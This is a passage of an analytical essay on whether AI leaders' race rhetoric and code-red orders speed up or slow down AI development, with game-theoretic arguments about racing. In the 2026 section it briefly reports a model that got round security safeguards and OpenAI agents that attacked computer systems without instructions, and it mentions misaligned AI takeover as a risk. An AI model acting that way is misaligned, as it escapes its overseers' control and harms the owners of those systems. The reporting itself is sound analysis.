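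Being at the frontier also doesn't guarantee that a company's safety researchers will get the resources they need. The Superalignment team worked at what was probably the world's leading AI developer but couldn't get the chips it had been promised. To justify its position, a company would have to show how much of its computing power and staff it devotes to research that companies behind the frontier couldn't do. Ideally, it would also show that this research reduced risk by more than the company's own progress increased it. Amodei believes Anthropic's record meets this standard, but nobody has measured either effect.

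### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The share sale still raised over $81 billion.

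*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the organisers' three main charges, which were that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is an accusation about fear of rivals, since a developer that thinks all the others are worse can justify almost any speed.

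The charge about the pause is accurate, but the statement also says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained on the day it took effect. The word better fits an earlier change. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its security standard to its models, it decided that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk of biological misuse. Even if that is right, the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

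The signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The signers include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Tegmark, who have both long warned about superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "e/acc" movement, which wants AI built as fast as possible. Verdon presumably doesn't object to Anthropic's speed. People with such different views could agree that the company's image was misleading without agreeing on what a safe company would do.

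Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which had given Anthropic its highest grade four months earlier. The grade and the statement are compatible, because a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still not be safe. The statement singles out Anthropic because the company markets itself as the safe one.

Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company had already said in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives", that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, comes closer to a reply. He denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he also rejects a general pause, partly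 because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he accepts a version of the reasoning the signatories object to, even though he now wants the industry to slow down.

### What rivalry squeezes

Rivalry puts the most pressure on safety work that delays the launch of a finished model. Each extra week of testing shortens a developer's lead by a week, and if the testing prevents a disaster, nobody may be able to prove it. Developers are even more likely to break promises to stop, because they have the most to lose by keeping them when a competitor is close. Research into controlling future systems doesn't delay launches, but it suffers because it needs chips that developers could use to earn money or train the next model.

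Other safety work survives competition fairly well. Anthropic found that it could unilaterally add its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse "at reasonable costs". Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing model behavior, and more frequent launches make automated tests more attractive. Published research can help attract staff. Documents now required by law should be less vulnerable to competition than the voluntary reports of 2025, because competitors must produce them too.

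Most of this pressure would exist even if the companies were competing only for customers. The belief that a rival's victory would be catastrophic adds a moral argument for giving in to the pressure. A manager might feel guilty about shortening a safety test to protect sales, but can believe that shortening it to keep superintelligence out of worse hands makes the world safer.

Fear of rivals gives AI developers a strong reason to protect their models from theft, because a stolen model could give a rival their lead. But the fear of moving too slowly can be stronger. DeepMind warned that exceptional security might have "substantial innovation costs", and Anthropic stopped promising protection against hostile states unless others provided it too. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, partly to improve that protection, so a company can resist the pressure to move quickly.

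## Do leaders' statements change how fast AI is developed?

A leader's statement changes when companies train and release models, or reach new capabilities, only if somebody acts on it. Amodei, for example, announced a delay to Anthropic's next model in an essay that also asked the rest of the industry to slow down. The delay pushed back the start of a training run, but nobody outside Anthropic had to do anything because of the essay.

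Public statements alone seem to have changed AI release dates very little. Orders inside companies have probably moved some releases by days or weeks, and government policy could move them by months. The evidence is thin in every case because companies rarely publish their original schedules.

### How words could become speed

Of leaders' statements, orders to staff take effect fastest. A chief executive can move engineers and chips to a project within days, or bring forward the release of a finished model. But this mostly redistributes the company's existing resources, so speeding up one product delays another.

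Money takes longer to affect the pace of development. A leader who persuades investors that a race is on may raise billions, but the company still has to order chips, find a site and connect it to the electricity grid. Fast-growing sales can also pay for all this, without any appeal to fear of rivals. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

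Talk of a race may also help a company attract researchers. If they come from a competitor, though, the competitor loses their work, and the field as a whole may hardly speed up.

Frightened legislators can speed up construction, as with Alder's power station, or slow a rival country down by denying it chips. The same speech might therefore speed up AI development in one place and delay it in another.

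Finally, competitors may hurry in response to a leader's statements, but a rival's release of a better model is usually a stronger reason to hurry.

### Why the timing can mislead

Leaders often talk about speed because AI is already moving fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this as the first reason for his September call to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Someone who only compared dates would therefore see calls for caution coincide with rapid progress, and might conclude that the calls had failed or even backfired.

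A rival's product can also cause both a leader's statement and the faster work that follows it. If Birch releases an excellent model on Monday, Alder's chief executive may declare an emergency on Tuesday, and Alder's engineers may work late all week. The engineers might have worked late without the declaration, since they can read the same reviews of Birch's model.

If a company releases a model every two months, a statement made on a random day has an even chance of coming less than a month before a release. A release soon after a speech is therefore little evidence that the speech sped up development, unless we know when the company had planned to release the model.

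### Google's "code red" after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, a council of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI projects, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in December and invited the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back to review its plans. Pichai moved teams to AI products ahead of a conference in May, according to 9to5Google. Google reportedly gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz wrote.

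Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Bove 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared. According to The Decoder, managers also wanted generative AI added within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

This is probably the clearest case of an internal order changing release dates, but Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, so it did not have to invent one in 100 days. It had offered LaMDA to a small number of people, and the first version of Bard ran on a smaller version of it. Worries about false and offensive answers had made companies cautious about releasing such systems. After the code red, Google was willing to take more of that risk. In its planning slides, Google made accuracy and safety priorities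 for a search chatbot but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as misinformation rather than prevent them.

Some of the more than 20 products that Google planned to unveil in 2023 also seem to have been under way before the alarm. Executives were already reviewing plans for several of them at the council's meeting, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

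The effect on Google's ability to build better models is harder to estimate. In April 2023 the company merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and it released the first Gemini models that December. The merger may have sped up Gemini, and the sense of emergency may have made the merger easier. But ChatGPT had given Google a strong reason to want a better model, regardless of how Pichai described the situation.

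The emergency was also mainly about money. ChatGPT threatened Google's $149 billion search business, and none of these accounts describes the company's executives as afraid that OpenAI would rule them.

### OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025

Three years later, Google alarmed OpenAI. On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that declared a code red and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he also asked staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

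OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the "code red" memo, far too soon for the memo to have produced the model. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished a working version before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that executives also told reporters it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

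The Verge's sources gave a different account, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. They said OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2's release for later in December and moved it up to the 9th. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

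Both accounts could be largely true, since OpenAI could have spent months on the model and still hurried its release. If The Verge's sources were right that the release had been planned for later in December, hurrying moved it up by at most 20 days. The sources were anonymous, but OpenAI's executives had a reason to play down the change, because they would not want customers to think they had rushed a product in a panic.

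The order may even have slowed some of the work most relevant to AGI, because Altman told staff to give agents lower priority. Agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, are arguably a bigger step towards AGI than a more pleasant chatbot. However, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the aim was to speed up improvement in the models themselves. Later models may therefore have benefited, but OpenAI has not published the earlier plans needed to check this.

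OpenAI also used the phrase "code red" more routinely than the headlines implied. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had used it several times to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). A full list of these episodes, with the planned and actual release dates for each, would be much better evidence than the single episode that leaked.

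### DeepSeek R1 and the promise of earlier releases

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model is a rare case where a leader's promise can be compared with dates announced beforehand. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". Altman praised the model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

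In December 2024, Altman had said that OpenAI planned to launch a small reasoning model, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. Neither model came out early. OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule, on 31 January, but did not release the full o3 until 16 April. It did use a version of o3 in a research tool launched on 2 February, which may have been one of the releases Altman meant.

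R1 is also a poor explanation for the huge American spending plans of that month. Microsoft said on 3 January, before R1's release, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. The day after the release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project that they said could cost $500 billion, and they could hardly have arranged it in a day. R1 may have helped to sustain spending later in the year, although investors first reacted by selling shares in the company that makes most of the chips.

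That February, Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted to release its next reasoning model, R2, sooner than the early May date it had planned. R2 had not come out by the end of May, and in August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems while trying to train it on Huawei's chips. The company's wish to hurry made little difference while it lacked chips that worked well enough.

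### Race talk and the growth of computing power

If talk of a race were speeding up the whole industry, the effect might show up in chip sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the amount of new computing power that companies add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

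Talk of an AGI race grew much louder in Washington over the same period. Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's call for a Manhattan Project came in 2024, and Trump's AI Action Plan followed in 2025. Because the growth rate of chip sales fell during this time, the figures don't support the idea that the rhetoric caused a new surge, though they don't show that it slowed sales either.

Growth rates are also easier to keep high when the starting amount is small. Suppose that companies add 1 unit of computing power in one quarter and 6 units in the same quarter a year later, an increase of 5. If they add 15 units in that quarter the following year, the increase is 9, even though growth has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold.

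Epoch AI connects the surge of 2023 with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which customers wanted to use, and with Nvidia's new H100, a much better chip for developers to buy. Further growth depends on how many chips factories can make and how quickly companies can find electricity for them, and a leader's speech cannot change either quickly.

Other measures give higher rates of growth:

- In Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The measure also takes account of how efficiently newer chips run AI models.
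- The computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year.

Someone could cite data centres to show that the race had intensified, or chip sales to show the opposite. A speech would also take a long time to affect either measure. If a politician persuaded investors in 2025 to pay for a data centre, the figures might not change until 2027. Epoch AI has seen signs that growth slowed further within the period since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

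The comparison also needs a measure of how much race talk there was. CSET's counts of news articles stop in 2020, before most of the relevant events. Without newer counts, the claim that race talk increased is only an impression, though probably a correct one.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, some leaders who had spoken of a race began calling for slower development. Two open appeals and three company decisions make it possible to compare what leaders said with what their companies did.

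| Date in 2026 | What happened | What stopped or moved |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees published an open letter | Nothing directly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
| September | Amodei called for slower progress | No training run that he named |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused again | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October |
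| 30 November | Amodei announced Anthropic's delay | The next model's main training run, from November to January at the earliest |

In the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop on a particular date, so the fact that training continued in August does not mean the letter failed.

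OpenAI's two pauses came soon after the letter, but each followed a specific safety concern. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the September pause followed the internet-access incident, in which a model had got round security safeguards. An incident like that would be a good reason to pause even without the letter. The letter may still have made employees readier to insist on a pause or managers readier to agree to one, but only people inside OpenAI could say whether it did.

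With his September essay, Amodei made one immediate commitment, to admit the embedded evaluators. This makes Anthropic's work easier to check but does not slow it down. He also proposed industry-wide limits on the rate of progress, which he thought would need help from governments. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Much of the work on the model presumably came before the essay, so the record does not show that the company ignored its chief executive.

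Amodei wrote in the September essay that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He came to favour slowing down after the acceleration that summer and after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had no instructions to attack. Because his statements were a response to these events, they could only have affected what happened afterwards.

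### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News reported this under the headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls for restraint.

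The dates do not align well enough to show that the calls for a slower pace had no effect. METR compared progress since October 2025 with earlier progress, and its staff finished their work at Anthropic on 29 October 2026. Amodei's essay appeared in September, so at most two of the roughly twelve months came after it. The training delay came later still. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The acceleration had therefore probably begun before the employees or Amodei asked for a slower pace.

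METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

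METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power that researchers use for experiments, and puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which

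software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment computing power)^0.45

Suppose that AI doubles a company's research labour, and the company doubles its computing power for experiments so that it can test the extra ideas. Progress then doubles. Doubling the labour alone would have raised progress by about 46%, so AI's direct contribution is less than half of the increase. But the company would have had less reason to buy the extra computing power without so many ideas from AI to test, so it is hard to divide the credit neatly.

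The main causes of faster AI development are better research tools and more chips. Leaders' statements may have helped raise money for the chips, but they are unlikely to have directly made researchers so much more productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how large that increase would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

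Overall AI progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that this takes about four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas become harder to find, Cotra thinks it may take around ten times as much today. Anthropic's employees have informally estimated that their internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

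The same model gives a rough estimate of how much a rousing speech could speed up progress. If a chief executive persuaded every researcher to work 80 hours a week instead of 50, with no loss of quality, labour would rise by 60% and software progress would speed up by a factor of the square root of 1.6, or about 26%. On Cotra's assumptions, software accounts for half to two-thirds of overall progress, so the models would improve about 13% to 18% faster. That would matter in a close race, but it is far from a doubling, and exhausted researchers could not work those hours for long.

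### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic's November announcement had more force than the September essay because it came with an order to postpone pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. According to Constantin, Anthropic will extend the delay if the alignment and security work is not good enough by January.

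Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is fairly modest as a share of Anthropic's own progress. If the company did nothing for six weeks of a year and worked at twice its old pace for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, nearly 1.8 times the old annual rate. It would actually lose less than six weeks of work, because researchers can run experiments and improve existing models while they wait.

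Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on future models. If it trained four such models in a year, its researchers would spend eight weeks without the newest one. They could keep using the previous model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much better the new one is. If each model is a large improvement, as it would be in an intelligence explosion, a two-week wait could slow research a good deal. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might become longer.

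Amodei's September essay may have caused the November delay, because a public statement can bind the person who makes it. He had told the whole industry to slow down, so he would have looked insincere if his own company had changed nothing, and employees and journalists could have quoted his words back to him. But the worries that led him to write the essay would also have been reasons to delay the model. The essay and the delay came only about two months apart, and no public document shows that Anthropic would have started in November if he had not published the essay.

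Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for the original date. Large projects often run late, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. The transfer of more than 100 employees to safety work makes that less likely here, since it took them away from other work whatever the original schedule was.

There is little sign so far that other companies slowed down because Anthropic did. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. The next day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, which proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI should become, but this would affect the timeline only if OpenAI changed its training schedule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Anthropic's steps but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.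 By that standard, the change would be tiny even if every American company copied the six-week delay.

### Chip rules and the next Chinese models

Government policy does not depend on whether a developer is willing to cooperate. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It targets foreign rentals of computing power that earlier export controls did not cover.

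Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November. Going from six months to a year would mean releasing two major models over two years instead of four. This is a far larger change than anyone has plausibly attributed to a code red.

The delay is only a forecast. The government may grant some of the licences the rule requires. Moonshot may find other chips, learn to use fewer, or miss its release dates for unrelated reasons. The sources may also have wanted to influence the debate, since American officials could read a long delay as proof that the rule works, and Chinese officials could read it as a reason to help Moonshot. By early December, the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, which was too short a time to change many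 release dates.

The forecast is believable, though, because computing power is already scarce in China. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 also shows that changing chips can cause problems for a developer.

Talk of a race probably helped to create the chip controls, because some of the officials behind them were afraid of Chinese AI. If so, leaders' words slowed AI development in China. The effect on American companies is less certain. They may feel able to take more time if their Chinese competitors are weaker, or they may be too worried about one another to slow down.

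### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a company's internal schedule before and after a statement. For each important model, researchers would need the planned and actual dates for the start of training, the end of training and the release. They would also need to know when and why managers moved staff or chips. These records could show whether Altman's memo sped up GPT-5.2 by three weeks or not at all, and whether Anthropic's delay began as a safety decision.

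A company could deposit its schedule with an outside evaluator before anyone knew which statements would become important, so that it couldn't invent an impressive original date later. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can let outsiders see such sensitive material. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. It explained that the redactions covered information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so concern about competitors makes the effects of competition harder to measure.

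Researchers would also need to compare the companies whose leaders declared an emergency, or "code red", after Google released Gemini 3 with any similar competitors whose leaders did not, since all of them saw the same model. If only the companies with a code red brought their releases forward, the declaration probably mattered. If all of them sped up by about the same amount, Gemini 3 itself would be the better explanation.

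A handful of cases would not be enough to tell whether leaders' statements speed up releases. Suppose releases typically miss their planned dates by about a month in either direction, and a statement makes them two weeks earlier on average. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 36 statements to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The public record contains only a few code reds and even fewer of the original release schedules.

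Forecasts made beforehand could replace the missing schedules, but they have not been accurate enough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5 times. Informed forecasts can miss by this much, so nobody can use them to detect whether a speech made development 5% faster or slower.

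## Is fear of a rival a good reason to race?

Racing against a dangerous rival can be sensible, but only under fairly narrow conditions. The rival must be likely to race whatever anyone else does, and the harm of coming second must outweigh the danger that another racer adds. Otherwise, even a purely selfish country may do better by holding back.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known version of the argument. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought China could still get it first. He wanted the United States to have "a healthy lead" so that it could "cash in" part of that lead on safety (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A country that is a year ahead can spend six extra months on alignment and still finish first, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. On this view, people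 who care about safety have a reason to want a long American lead, which would also put Washington in a strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

Amodei makes a similar argument. He told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting chip controls "aren't really opposed", because he particularly worries about the United States and China being evenly matched. Anthropic adds that democracies already have far more computing power, so their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. A country can therefore try to stay ahead by slowing its rival without speeding up its own work.

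Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI, or something about as powerful, is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

The argument for racing holds only if AGI is near, it would give the winner a decisive advantage, the rival would be dangerous if it won, and the rival is racing too. If AGI is fifty years away, nobody has to hurry. If it brings no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up later. A country could let a harmless rival win, and it could take its time if nobody else were racing.

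The first assumption is easier to accept now than it was in 2025, since AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is much more doubtful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a war. If AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, he adds, it's not obvious that the United States would still control it.

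### Why racing wins in the prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with a table of payoffs. The first number in each pair is your country's and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, you get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, you get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so you don't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, and both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so only the order of the numbers matters.

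### What if the winner can lose too?

The table leaves out most of the danger of the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as 100 million deaths. AI systems with the wrong goals could take over. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power. A frightened country could start a war to stop its rival. Smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

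Making AI do what its builders intend directly removes only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. The other dangers require laws, treaties and time for people to adjust, and governments can't pass good laws faster just because laboratories are working faster. Racing also leaves less time for technical safety work. If each generation of models is replaced after six months instead of a year, researchers have half as long to study it. Discovering that the next model is dangerous also does little good if competition prevents the researchers' employer from stopping.

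Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs in three steps. The numbers below are your country's.

| | Both hold back | Only you race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race endangers both countries | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

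The first change does not alter the best choice. A mutual race is now worse for everyone, but racing still beats holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. So two governments could both accept that a race would be terrible and race anyway.

The second change reflects doubts that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up cheaply by copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a government worried that its rival might race would still race.

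Only the last change gives a country a positive reason to hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each country now does best by holding back if it expects the other to do so. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a country's expected payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is more than one third.

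A sceptic who doubts that cooperation with China would work could object that this result depends on raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 5. But a similar result is possible without that change. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so the payoff for racing alone should probably fall too. If it fell to 2, holding back would be the better reply to a rival that held back, even if cooperation were still worth only 3. The threshold for *p* would then be one half. The strongest argument against racing is therefore the danger to a country that wins, more than the danger of a close contest.

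### A rival that will certainly race

In every version of the table, a country whose rival races gets a higher payoff by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They mention one reason to doubt that it should. Human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and their payoffs don't capture this.

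An example shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose the rival is certain to race. If your country stays out, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the rival wins. If your country joins in, the extra haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 40%, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. Count a catastrophe as 0, your own victory as 1 and the rival's victory as *d*. The expected values are:

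- staying out: 0.8*d*
- racing: 0.6 × (1 + *d*)/2

The two are equal when *d* is 0.6, so your country should race if it thinks losing would be less than 60% as good as winning, and stay out if it thinks losing would be better than that. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 70%, the dividing line would fall to about 0.23. A government that considers foreign rule as bad as extinction should race in both cases. A government has much less reason to race if it expects to survive a defeat, keep its nuclear weapons and perhaps recover.

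Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it is unrealistic to be certain a rival will race, because no country is bound to race and each can influence the other. If the United States races, China may conclude that it has to race as well. The pair wrote in 2025 that governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download. In a real race, governments would probably spend more and restrict both the movement of researchers and access to the models.

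This answer is right about certainty, but racing can be the better choice even when a country isn't certain its rival will race. According to the paper's final table, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The evidence on China's aims doesn't support a probability that high for a state-led race to AGI, though the evidence could change.

A country can also hold back without giving up, by keeping the chips, power stations and researchers it would need to start again. If it discovered a rival's project early enough, it would lose only part of its position, so the payoff of 0 for being the only one to hold back is too pessimistic. How early it could discover the project matters more than the exact numbers in the table.

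### War, loss of control and tyranny at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China has a reason to attack before the United States finishes. If China doesn't attack, the Americans could still lose control of a system they built in a hurry. If they keep control, the few people who command it could overthrow American democracy. If each of these dangers had a one in five chance of ruining the victory, the United States would have only about an even chance of escaping all three, even if it was sure to finish first.

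The argument is weakest on war. In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of a race, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The United States might therefore win without provoking an attack, because China's leaders never saw the danger. But if they don't see it, they probably aren't racing to superintelligence either, and the United States has less need to hurry. The risk of war returns if they do see it. A supporter of racing has to believe that China is alarmed enough to race but not alarmed enough to attack, which is possible but a narrower position than it first appears.

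Rendall and colleagues name three risks: losing the race, war, and loss of human control. They question Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety. He seems to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could then intimidate China into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government with tolerable consequences. He also assumes that whoever governed in Washington would want to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration had announced its pursuit of AI dominance but shown little concern about alignment.

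That last objection seems the most serious. A lead gives a developer time to be careful, but the leader can always find a reason to put off using it. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run shows that a developer near the front will sometimes give up time. But six weeks is short, and the decision was made by a company, not a government.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries should share what they learn about safety even without a treaty, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a technique that makes AI obedient also makes it more useful to a dictator, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Sharing methods for detecting dangerous behaviour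 would probably be safer than sharing methods for making AI follow orders.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Six weeks after Wang told Trump that America must win the "AI War", he, Hendrycks and Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed deterrence instead of a race. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Because each state would know this in advance, none would try to reach superintelligence.

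The proposal has a real attraction, because it does not depend on trust. It uses the fear of domination, which normally makes countries hurry, to make them stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might delay the most dangerous systems and give negotiators time to reach an agreement. But they raise several problems:

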